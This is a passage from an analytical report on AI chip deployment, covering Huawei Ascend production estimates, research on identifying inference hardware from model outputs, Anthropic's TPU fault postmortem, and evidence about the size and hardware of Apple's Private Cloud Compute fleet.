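Memory is a second check on the high estimates. Patel and colleagues calculate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the American announcement of controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei and that 80 per cent of chips survive packaging. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C eight. After the production of late 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, the remaining stock was:

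13 million × 0.8 − (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.8 million stacks

That is enough for another 280,000 910Cs, so the high count for 2025 fits the known supply of both memory and dies. If the stockpile estimates are roughly right, the best available figure is 700,000 to 800,000 finished Ascends in total.

### Figures for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected production to fall in 2026 as foreign memory ran out. They thought CXMT could supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million Ascends, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown, with each group's computing power calculated using Epoch AI's method.

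| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese, and not high-bandwidth memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The two forecasts give similar estimates of the production that Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could support. They differ mostly because of the 950PR, which Huawei released in March 2026 for prefill and recommendation. The headline of TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) describes the chip's memory as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the LPDDR in Meta's MTIA 2i, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. A teardown could show which type of memory the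 chip uses.

Patel and colleagues had judged LPDDR unsuitable for large-scale inference. Huawei responded by using the slower memory for prefill, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. The 950PR reads memory at 1,600 gigabytes a second, half the 910C's rate, so during decode it could generate at most 23 tokens a second for one user of a 70-gigabyte model.

The weakest entries in the table depend on estimates of smuggled memory. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, treated the excess as payment for smuggled memory, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. The table attributes 150,000 of the 910Cs to smuggled memory because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory in 2025 and saved an equal amount of its stockpile for 2026.

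Unit counts overstate Huawei's growth. Production rises by nearly 90 per cent from 2025 to 2026, but computing power rises by only about two-thirds, from 530,000 H100-equivalents to 880,000. The newer 950 has less peak computing power than the 910C on this measure. Huawei cut each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC produces fewer defective dies at the smaller size.

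IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those for 600,000 910Cs. That doesn't confirm the figure of 1.5 million chips. All the chips in Epoch AI's table have two processor dies, so 1.5 million of them would need 3 million dies, almost twice the reported maximum.

### From shipments to use

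In September 2026, David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many Ascends, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Wang didn't name the customers or say how many chips a supernode contains. If each were a CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips, the total would be about 384,000. Few of the supernodes can be the 8,192-chip system that Huawei planned for the end of the year, because a thousand of those would need 8.2 million chips, about three times Huawei's estimated production from 2024 to 2026.

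The word "shipped" supports stage four, as does a claim by another Huawei chairman, Eric Xu, that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relays this claim from The Register. Export controls had made Nvidia easier to outsell there, and Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is hard to measure.

There is less evidence about use, and it is less favorable to Huawei. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends but, according to Epoch AI, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that most of DeepSeek's inference still ran on Western hardware. Epoch AI says Chinese laboratories are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

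It is also unclear how many Ascends Huawei runs in its own cloud. Epoch AI assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers as a group, without separating Huawei from the companies it sells to. Production counts therefore don't show how many Huawei owns.

### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba and Baidu, which both run large cloud services in China, also design accelerators. Alibaba does so through its subsidiary T-Head. Epoch AI lists both companies among those scaling up production and competing with Huawei for Chinese memory. According to TrendForce, T-Head has reportedly been testing CXMT's newest high-bandwidth memory for use with its processors. Both reports concern manufacturing, and the memory test is evidence about a future chip rather than one already in a datacenter.

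The supply of stacked memory sets a rough ceiling on the number of such chips. If Huawei took 80 per cent of the 13 million foreign stacks, all other Chinese designers had 2.6 million between them, enough for about 430,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about CXMT, they would have enough for only about 70,000 more in 2026. Alibaba and Baidu have to share both amounts with Cambricon and others. Smuggling could raise the ceiling, and it doesn't apply to chips that use ordinary memory, as Huawei's 950PR probably does.

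## Tests that infer the hardware from a model's answers

Customers of an online AI service can't examine its chips the way laboratories examined Huawei's Ascend to identify its dies. But the text they receive can contain traces of the chip that produced it, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Researchers have used these traces to tell Nvidia GPUs apart, sometimes with perfect accuracy. The method requires a copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude. Researchers have barely tested it on in-house chips.

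### Why chips disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

In the first line, the machine rounds 1004 down to 1000 twice, so both fours are lost. In the second, it adds the fours first to get 8, then rounds 1008 up to 1010.

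A language model scores every possible next token by computing many such sums. Suppose the score for "Yes" is 1000 + 4 + 4, and the score for "No" is 1000 + 6 − 3. Chip A adds from left to right, and chip B adds the small numbers first.

| | Exact sum | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "Yes" | 1008 | 1000 | 1010 |
| Score for "No" | 1003 | 1010 | 1000 |
| Token with the higher score | Yes | No | Yes |

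Many models store their intermediate results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format accurate to between two and three decimal digits, although chips usually add at a higher precision and round afterwards. Rounding changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied. But each token depends on those before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the text.

Both the chip and its software determine the order of addition. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the smallest arithmetic unit on Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total in one step. That step is fixed at manufacture, but software determines how the results are combined. Different A100 cards running the same software gave identical results, so rounding can identify a type of chip but not an individual one.

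In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 38 per cent on an A100 system. On one H100 system "Yes" and "No" were tied, and on another "Yes" had 56 per cent. The two H100 systems differed only in their serving software, so software alone was enough to break the tie.

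### Recognising a GPU

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues made an early attempt to identify the chips that language models run on. They asked a model for random words and recorded the probabilities of its candidate tokens. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on the digits of those probabilities.

When the testers knew which model was running and could run it themselves, the classifier distinguished an A100 from an A6000 every time. In a harder test with 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the attention software, it identified the right combination 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for random guessing. It made no mistakes when the model ran in bfloat16, but was right only about 68 per cent of the time with the other 16-bit format, FP16.

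The results were much worse without access to the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, its accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even in this test, the classifier only had to recognise number formats rather than chips. It also still used the output probabilities, which most services don't return. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, returned them.

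Wimbauer and colleagues identified the GPU a model ran on using only the text of its answers. They built 30 systems from four serving programs, six versions of the attention software and three GPUs (the H100, the A100 and the smaller L4). They sent each system nearly 7,000 prompts, including yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, their classifier identified the GPU every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough.

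That perfect score is for a fairly easy task, because the classifier had been trained on answers from each of the systems. With the kind of randomness that chat services usually add, accuracy for the GPU fell to between 58 and 78 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. If the classifier had also been trained at the wrong temperature, accuracy was between 34 and 42 per cent, hardly better than guessing. A classifier trained on three GPUs can only choose among those three, so it would label a TPU as whichever GPU it most resembled.

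### Tests on other chips

Zhang and colleagues included one in-house chip, Amazon's Inferentia. Using the output probabilities of a known model, their classifier distinguished it from AMD and Nvidia chips 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Each company's chip ran its own software, so the classifier may have recognised the software instead. That hardly matters for detecting Amazon's chips, because Amazon's software is made for them.

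A second kind of test measures how far a provider's answers are from those of a trusted machine. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) designed such a test to catch providers that run a degraded model. It can detect compression to 4 bits within about 300 tokens, and it treats differences between chips as noise. In November 2025 they used it on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, including Groq and Cerebras, which run their own unusual chips. Groq's answers were close to the reference, so anyone guessing the hardware from these distances could easily have mistaken its chip for a GPU. Cerebras's answers were further away, but it used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap.

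The most detailed evidence on TPUs comes from AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran it on two generations of TPU, three Nvidia GPUs and an Intel processor. The model produces five candidate structures and ranks them. Moving from a TPU v5e to a v6e, with the same input and the same random numbers, changed the top-ranked candidate in 18.0 per cent of 300 predictions. Recompiling the program never changed the top-ranked candidate on either TPU, but changed it in 7.3 per cent of predictions on the L4, one of the Nvidia GPUs.

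TPUs therefore seem consistent enough to leave a recognisable trace. But when Pazienza switched the model to more precise arithmetic, all five accelerators agreed on nearly every prediction, so an owner could remove most of the trace the same way.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared individual operations across platforms and found 13 that gave faulty results on Huawei's chips. Most of them are used only in training, so a user's questions would rarely trigger the faults. None of these experiments tried to recognise a TPU or a Trainium chip from a language model's answers, and none included Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA.

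### Faults that appeared on only one kind of chip

In August 2025, Claude users began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three faults. It also states that Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Two of the faults occurred only on TPUs, which makes the episode a natural experiment.

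On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own service. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers sometimes got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The other TPU fault involved rounding. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit format, but Google's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the program could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in late August, believing that it had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate search for the most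 likely tokens. The search failed only at certain batch sizes, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

The third fault was in routing and was unrelated to the type of chip. Anthropic's system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long prompts. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16 per cent in the worst hour.

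A user who saw Thai characters that week can now conclude that they probably came from a TPU, but had no way to know at the time. The reports "looked like random, inconsistent degradation" even to Anthropic, because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates. A normal answer was no evidence against a TPU, since most answers from the faulty servers were presumably normal. The TPU faults also didn't affect customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, but that doesn't show that Google was running it on other chips.

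Users also could not have worked out how much of Claude ran on TPUs. The 16 per cent figure refers to misrouted requests, and Anthropic published no comparable figure for the TPU faults. The postmortem is better evidence than the symptoms, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing faults in its own service. According to it, both TPUs and Trainium were serving real requests, which is stage six of the deployment ladder.

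### Other causes of the same differences

A change of chip is only one reason answers differ, and often not the main one. Cankaya found that the number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and then the model of GPU. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software on the same type of chip changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

Batching can also affect a model's answers, because the number of requests a chip handles together can change the order in which it adds numbers. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one small model's score on a mathematics contest varied between set-ups, with a standard deviation of more than 8 percentage points.

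A model's answers can differ between GPUs for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes test runs that continued past midnight. The share of prompts with different answers rose by as much as 37.6 per cent, when there should have been no difference, probably because some models' templates insert the current date into the prompt.

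Long-term monitoring can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is in the model, the software or the chip. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. The method can detect a single step of further training, and would cost about 14 cents a year for an endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

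Routing is another problem, because a provider can spread one customer's requests over several kinds of chip. Suppose the provider randomly sends 90 per cent of requests to GPUs and the rest to an in-house chip. The chance that all 113 prompts in the shortest test reach GPUs is 0.9 to the power of 113, or about one in 150,000. The tester would almost always get a mixture of answers that matches neither chip.

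### Speed as a clue

Speed is easier to measure than rounding but is weaker evidence about the chip. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Karvonen and colleagues note that this often makes a service two to three times as fast without changing the distribution of its answers.

By the calculation in the first section, one Ironwood TPU can give a single user at most 105 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. A user who measures 200 tokens a second might be using one Ironwood with speculative decoding, two that share the weights, or some other chip. If the model is closed, the user doesn't know how many weights it has either.

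Timing also varies when the hardware stays the same. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) measured ten language models on one server with two H100s. Each model had its own pattern of response times for the same prompt, and its timing also varied with the type of prompt. Only extreme speeds are much help in identifying the hardware. Thousands of tokens a second from a very large model suggest a chip that keeps the weights in SRAM, but that could be one of Groq's, one of Cerebras's or the decode chip in Amazon's Trainium3SR system.

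### What a test needs and what a match proves

To recognise a chip by how it rounds numbers, a tester needs the model's weights and a reference machine with the same chip. The table shows which in-house chips meet both conditions. The entry for DeepSeek relies on press reports cited in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

| Service and chip | Are the weights public? | Can outsiders get the chip? |
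|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Ergo model on Trainium3 | Yes | Yes, by renting it |
| DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950 | Yes | Yes, by buying it |
| Claude on TPUs and Trainium | No | Yes, by renting them |
| Microsoft's Copilot on Maia 200 | No | No |
| Facebook's feed on MTIA | No | No |

The test therefore can't be used on the chips that outsiders know least about. It would be most useful on DeepSeek, because a match would be direct evidence that Ascend chips process users' requests, which production counts can't provide.

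A provider could fake even an exact match. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small Qwen model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. Such a program is far too slow to serve many customers, but it could fake a few answers. A provider could also hide its hardware by adding a little random noise. Signed hardware statements, which Apple's servers produce, avoid both problems because they don't depend on rounding.

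A match would not show how many chips the provider has, and measuring the share of requests that they handle would require the provider's help. Cankaya proposes that providers record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is divided among chips and the batch size at each step. An auditor could then recompute a random sample of requests and check that every bit matches. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in a sample of k is:

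1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,200 would reveal a false record 96 per cent of the time. If the records covered every request, the method could confirm a claimed share and so establish stage seven. Cankaya has so far tested it only on Nvidia's GPUs. The method would also require companies such as Anthropic to let an auditor use their secret weights.

### How rarely developers name their chips

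Few developers say what hardware they use, even for training. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation and code of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in May 2026. For more than 40 per cent, they found no sign of which chips had trained the model. Among closed models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, only 38 per cent have an entry for training hardware.

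Ríos and colleagues call inference hardware just as opaque, but give no percentage. They cite Epoch AI tests in which one open model, GLM-4.6, scored from about 0 to 85 per cent on a set of science questions, depending on the provider, and they list hardware among the possible causes. But the questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A score near zero therefore suggests a broken set-up, such as answers cut off too early, rather than a different chip.

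OpenAI and Anthropic have been linked publicly to TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. According to Ríos and colleagues, neither company has disclosed which chips it used to train each model or how it divides its training among them.

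## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which hardware answers a request

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs on Apple's servers and handles requests from Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, that are too demanding for a phone, tablet or Mac. Before a device encrypts and sends a request, it checks the server's attestation, a signed statement of the software the server is running. An attestation is much stronger evidence of which hardware answered a single request than the rounding errors in a model's answers. But it reveals almost nothing about how many servers Apple has or how busy they are. Evidence on those questions comes from production estimates, Apple's statements, leaked photographs and the accounts of former employees.

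### Why Apple started with Mac chips

A server has to read a prompt to answer it, so Apple can't protect prompts the way it protects private messages, which only the sender and the recipient can decrypt. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes a server that can read prompts but gives Apple's own staff no access to them.

Apple had already developed most of the parts of Private Cloud Compute for the iPhone. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside Apple's chips, holds keys that nobody can copy out of it. Secure Boot stops a machine from starting software that Apple hasn't signed. Servers built on Apple's chips had both features, and Apple could run a stripped-down version of its existing operating systems on them.

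Using Mac chips also kept Apple's initial costs low. Apple calls the processors only "Apple silicon", but press reports identify the first ones as the M2 Ultra, which Apple had already designed for its most expensive desktop Macs. The design cost F in the earlier break-even formula was therefore close to zero, apart from the server boards and software, so Apple could justify a much smaller fleet than a company that designs a chip only for its datacenters. The drawback was that Apple had to run large language models on a chip meant for desktop computers.

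### One request, step by step

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone that communicates with PCC. On the version of macOS they tested, summarising a text or drafting a reply to an email required PCC, while proofreading and image generation ran on the device. The device chooses without telling the user. A request to PCC then goes through these steps:

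1. The device collects tokens that prove it may use the service. Apple signs them without seeing their contents, a technique called a blind signature, so it can't later connect a token to a user.
2. The device asks for servers, which Apple calls nodes. The message travels through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. Apple's load balancer, the system that distributes the work, replies with a small set of nodes that are likely to be free.
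3. Each node provides its attestation. This contains measurements, which are short codes calculated from the node's software. Any change to the software changes the codes.
4. The device checks that Apple has certified the node's keys. It also compares the measurements with the transparency log, a public list of software releases from which Apple can't remove an entry without detection. If either check fails, the device won't send that node the request.
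5. The device encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it. The load balancer and the rest of the datacenter can't.
6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data. It keeps no general log and has no remote login for Apple's staff. It also replaces the encryption keys for its stored data at every restart, which makes anything left over unreadable.

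Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic method can force a machine to delete data it has read. Keeping the promise to delete data depends on the node's software, so outsiders need to know exactly which software the node is running.

### What the check proves

The evidence about software is fairly strong. Apple promised to publish every production release within 90 days of adding it to the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains how anyone with a suitable Mac can download a release, start it in a simulated node and look for faults. Apple offers $100,000 to anyone who gets a node to run unattested code, and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks.

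Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but found that Apple releases only part of the source code and that outsiders can't compile it to check that it produces the software on the nodes. The published code checks the signature on one kind of token, but the live service accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. It also accepted some "one-time" tokens two to five times. The token faults affect who can use the service and how well it hides users' identities, but not which machine answers.

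According to *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, another gap is that attestation covers the installed software but not some of the configuration files that the software reads. The post also says that Apple fixed a flaw in 2026 that allowed files to be overwritten while a node was starting up.

The evidence about hardware depends more on trusting Apple. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and checks the server again at the datacenter while an outside observer monitors the process. It issues the certificate that devices look for only after these checks. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of these controls. But Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", as the security firm Trail of Bits wrote in *PCC* (2024). Apple has no obvious reason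 to certify a server with some other chip inside, but if it did, users' devices would accept it.

The device's check isn't designed to tell the user which model of chip answered, but researchers can get some of that information from the published software, because a release has to support the hardware it runs on. Miller, in *Apple plans M5-based Private Cloud Compute architecture for Apple Intelligence*, found a PCC release in early 2026 that named a new machine, J226C, with Apple's M5 chip. Attestation to a release identifies a node's chip only if that release supports a single machine.

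Newer features complicate this because one request can involve several nodes. Apple's security guide describes nodes that check other nodes' attestations on the device's behalf, according to an August 2026 copy captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. The device may therefore directly check only the first machine to handle the request.

Even with these gaps, PCC is clearly at stage six of the deployment ladder, serving real requests. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues sent it two standard sets of exam questions and received answers from Apple's own model. Such direct evidence isn't available for Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA.

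### Why it gives no count

The transparency log lists software releases, not machines, so it is the same whether Apple installs a release on ten nodes or 10,000. The load balancer shows each device only a few nodes, and the features that stop Apple from tracking users also make it hard for outsiders to map the fleet.

Response times don't reveal the load either. Dittmar and colleagues measured a median of 22 seconds for questions that got the model stuck in a loop, and about 3 seconds for those on which it returned nothing. These times include internet delays and depend mostly on what the model was doing, so a quick answer could come from a small idle fleet or a large busy one.

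Researchers might be able to estimate the number of nodes by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose they record the certificates of 500 different nodes one week and 500 the next, and 25 nodes appear in both samples. If the load balancer picks nodes at random, the fleet has about:

500 × 500 ÷ 25 = 10,000 nodes

But the load balancer favours free nodes and may also favour some locations, so the same nodes would appear too often and the estimate would be too low. Apple also limits how much anyone can sample. Dittmar and colleagues could get about 1,000 requests a day from one long-lived token, and as few as 400 in a row could block a token for a month or two. Nobody seems to have published such a count of nodes, and it wouldn't show how busy they were.

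### The expansion to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's datacenters. iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini* describes five new models that Apple developed with Google's help and where each one runs. Two run on users' devices. AFM 3 Cloud, which handles most server requests, and ADM 3 Cloud, which makes and edits images, run on Apple silicon. Only AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software, runs on the Nvidia GPUs.

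In March, Saleem wrote in a press report, *Apple's Baltra ASIC Can't Come Soon Enough*, that a future Siri chatbot would run on Google's TPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google instead uses its own Titan security chip and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with Intel processors, which can isolate data while they process it. This may be partly because Google didn't announce the TPU 8tx, its chip for confidential inference, until November.

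At first, there was little evidence of use. Nvidia announced that its GPUs "are now used" in PCC, but in the next paragraph wrote that they "will support" Apple's models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a preview over the summer, during which Apple would gradually add the full set of protections. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed capacity, locations or financial terms, and that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's.

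Google's datacenters provide better proof of hardware than Apple's in one respect, because Apple requires parts there that an attacker could use to steal data to have at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. All later checks depend on a root of trust, so an attacker or a dishonest vendor would have to defeat two roots of trust. Nvidia's attestation also gives evidence that a GPU is a genuine Nvidia product. On Apple silicon, Apple makes the chip, certifies it and approves the software. In both places, Apple decides which software its devices will trust.

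The expansion also makes it less clear where a particular request went, because Apple's devices now accept two kinds of hardware. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked what evidence users and developers have about where PCC processed a request. Devices can produce a report on their PCC requests, which might contain the answer, but Apple doesn't mention the report in its announcement.

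#### The hardware ledger

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, meaning a list that it can add to but not secretly alter. It calls the ledger "cryptographically verifiable" but doesn't say who can verify it, and there is no good evidence that outsiders can read it. In the same announcement, Apple promises to publish the software and give researchers tools and access to live nodes, but makes no such promise about the ledger. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), which covers a talk that Apple's head of security engineering gave later that month, mentions verifiable hardware inventories but not public access to them.

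If Apple published the ledger, outsiders could count the machines in Google's datacenters that Apple has approved for PCC. That count would be better than any of the estimates for TPUs or Trainium, although the machines could still be idle. Apple could instead publish only a digest of the ledger, which would let outsiders detect changes without learning the ledger's contents or length.

Apple promised more detail in an update to its security guide later in 2026. The copy captured on 14 August has chapters on agents, image generation and video from home security cameras. No chapter title mentions Google Cloud or Nvidia, though the chapters themselves could still cover the Google machines. ConductAtlas had recorded no further change by its last successful capture on 21 October, and Apple doesn't appear to have published the full update by then.

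### Physical evidence of Apple's servers

In May 2024, SemiAnalysis concluded that Apple was making extra M2 Ultra chips for AI servers, two weeks before Apple announced that PCC would run on its own silicon. *Apple's AI Strategy* (Patel and Xie, 2024) reported that Apple was sharply increasing production of the M2 Ultra, even though it sold the chip only in the Mac Studio and the Mac Pro, demand for expensive desktops was weak, and no new model was due. Apple was also buying too few GPUs to be among Nvidia's ten largest customers.

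The inference was good, but the same article also reported that Apple had cancelled the M3 Ultra, which Apple released in 2025. Subtracting Mac sales from chip production is also an unreliable way to count server chips. Suppose analysts estimate production at 1 million chips and Mac sales at 800,000, which leaves 200,000 chips for servers. If each estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent, the number left for servers could be anywhere from 20,000 to 380,000.

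The next evidence came from the Houston factory. MacRumors' *Apple Starts Shipping Made-in-America AI Servers Early* (2025) quotes Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, as saying in October 2025 that the servers "will be installed in our data centers". The introduction to Tom's Hardware's *Apple's Houston-built AI servers are now shipping, according to CEO Tim Cook* reports this as Apple having "begun deploying" them. Khan's statement is evidence only that production and delivery had begun. Photographs taken at the factory can't show any later stage, because the servers in them haven't left yet.

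The software release that Miller found is better evidence for the M5 than a rumour, because Apple published it. It shows that Apple had prepared PCC software for an M5 machine, but not how many it had installed. Miller also notes that Apple never moved PCC to the M3 Ultra, and that a reported move to M4 chips doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale.

#### The leaked photographs

In August 2026 an account on X posted photographs of what it called an "Apple M5 Server". Charlton's *Leaked Images Give First Look at Apple's AI Servers* (2026) reports that the account has a record of leaking Apple hardware and described the machine as "most likely" part of PCC. The photographs show small circuit boards packed into a case that fits a datacenter rack. Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5* (2026) describes boards with latches for quick replacement,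 a sticker with an Apple-style part number and a single processor on the board shown in close-up. Cult of Mac's *Leaked photos purportedly show Apple's custom AI servers* adds that an Apple logo is visible on a chip with its thermal paste wiped off.

The two articles give different numbers of boards. Cult of Mac reports four columns of eight, or 32 boards. Notebookcheck describes two rows of eight and a service diagram with 14 numbered positions, and suggests the diagram may not match the layout exactly. The pictures may show a prototype.

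The model of the chip is also inferred from the caption. Some people thought it might be the more powerful M5 Ultra, but others replied that the boards look too small. Opening the package and measuring the die, as laboratories did with Huawei's Ascend, would settle the question.

The table separates what outsiders could observe from what they concluded.

| Evidence | What is visible or documented | What is inferred | Stage it supports |
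|---|---|---|---|
| M2 Ultra production, May 2024 | Estimates that Apple was making more chips than its Macs needed | The rest were for AI servers | 3 |
| Houston factory, October 2025 | Apple's statement that servers were shipping | Apple has since installed them | 3, and the start of 4 |
| PCC software, early 2026 | A release that names an M5 machine | M5 machines are answering requests | 2; later stages likely |
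| Leaked photographs, August 2026 | Boards with an Apple chip in a rack-mounted case | The chip is an M5, and the case is a PCC server in regular use | 2 |

The software and the photographs support each other, because both point to a server with M5 chips and they seem to come from independent sources. Miller's release and the August security guide may also explain why Apple would use such a small chip. The release refers to an "Agent Worker", and the guide describes agent software that coordinates work across other nodes. If the M5 machines mainly do this coordination, they don't need to run the largest models themselves. This is speculative, since neither source describes how Apple divides the work.

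### How 10 per cent in use became 90 per cent on shelves

On 2 March 2026, The Information reported that Apple servers had been left in warehouses, in an article apparently titled *Apple Discusses Google Hosting New Siri as Need for Cloud Help Grows*. According to MacRumors, The Information attributed this to low usage, with only 10 per cent of PCC's capacity in use on average. Within a day, other outlets had merged the claims about warehoused servers and low usage.

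| Account | What the 10 per cent refers to | What is in warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| MacRumors, AppleInsider and 9to5Mac | Capacity in use, on average | Some servers |
| Saleem | Capacity "actively deployed within data centers" | About 90 per cent of capacity |
| KOCPC | Capacity in use | Up to 90 per cent of servers |
| Particle.news | Capacity deployed in datacenters | Some servers |

Saleem read "not in use" as "not installed", and so reported that the idle 90 per cent were on warehouse shelves. KOCPC's *Apple's AI servers sitting empty! Reports say up to 90% sitting idle* (2026) kept 10 per cent as the share in use but, like Saleem, said the other 90 per cent were in warehouses. Particle.news' *Apple Reportedly Taps Google Servers in Its Data Centers*, which relied on a Chinese site's account, said only "some" servers were in warehouses but described the 10 per cent as "deployed" rather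 than in use. It also reversed the news about Google, reporting that Google would run servers inside Apple's buildings.

Suppose Apple has 1,000 servers. In the version that fits the closest accounts of the report, 50 are in a warehouse and 950 are installed, and at 10 per cent use the installed servers do work that 95 fully loaded ones could handle. In Saleem's version, 900 are in the warehouse and only 100 are installed. The first version puts 95 per cent of the servers at stage five or later on the deployment ladder, and the second puts only 10 per cent there.

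The original figure is also uncertain because nobody has explained how the former employees who gave it measured capacity, or whether they included the servers in warehouses. The figure predates the new Siri, which Apple unveiled in June and MacRumors expected to raise demand quickly. AppleInsider found the report inconsistent because the report criticised Apple for investing too little in servers while describing servers that Apple didn't use.

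### Underused and too weak at the same time

The report also described PCC as too weak for the newest models. A reader commenting on 9to5Mac's *Some Apple AI servers are reportedly sitting unused on warehouse shelves* objected that this made no sense, because Apple could spread the work over its idle machines. That would work for many small requests, but not necessarily for one very large model.

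Saleem gives the reported size of the model behind the new Siri as 1.2 trillion weights, or 1,200 gigabytes at one byte per weight. If a fleet had 1,000 nodes with 100 gigabytes of memory each, 900 of them would be free at 10 per cent load, and together they could hold 75 copies of the model. But each copy would have to be split over 12 nodes, which would exchange intermediate results for every token, so users could still wait too long for an answer.

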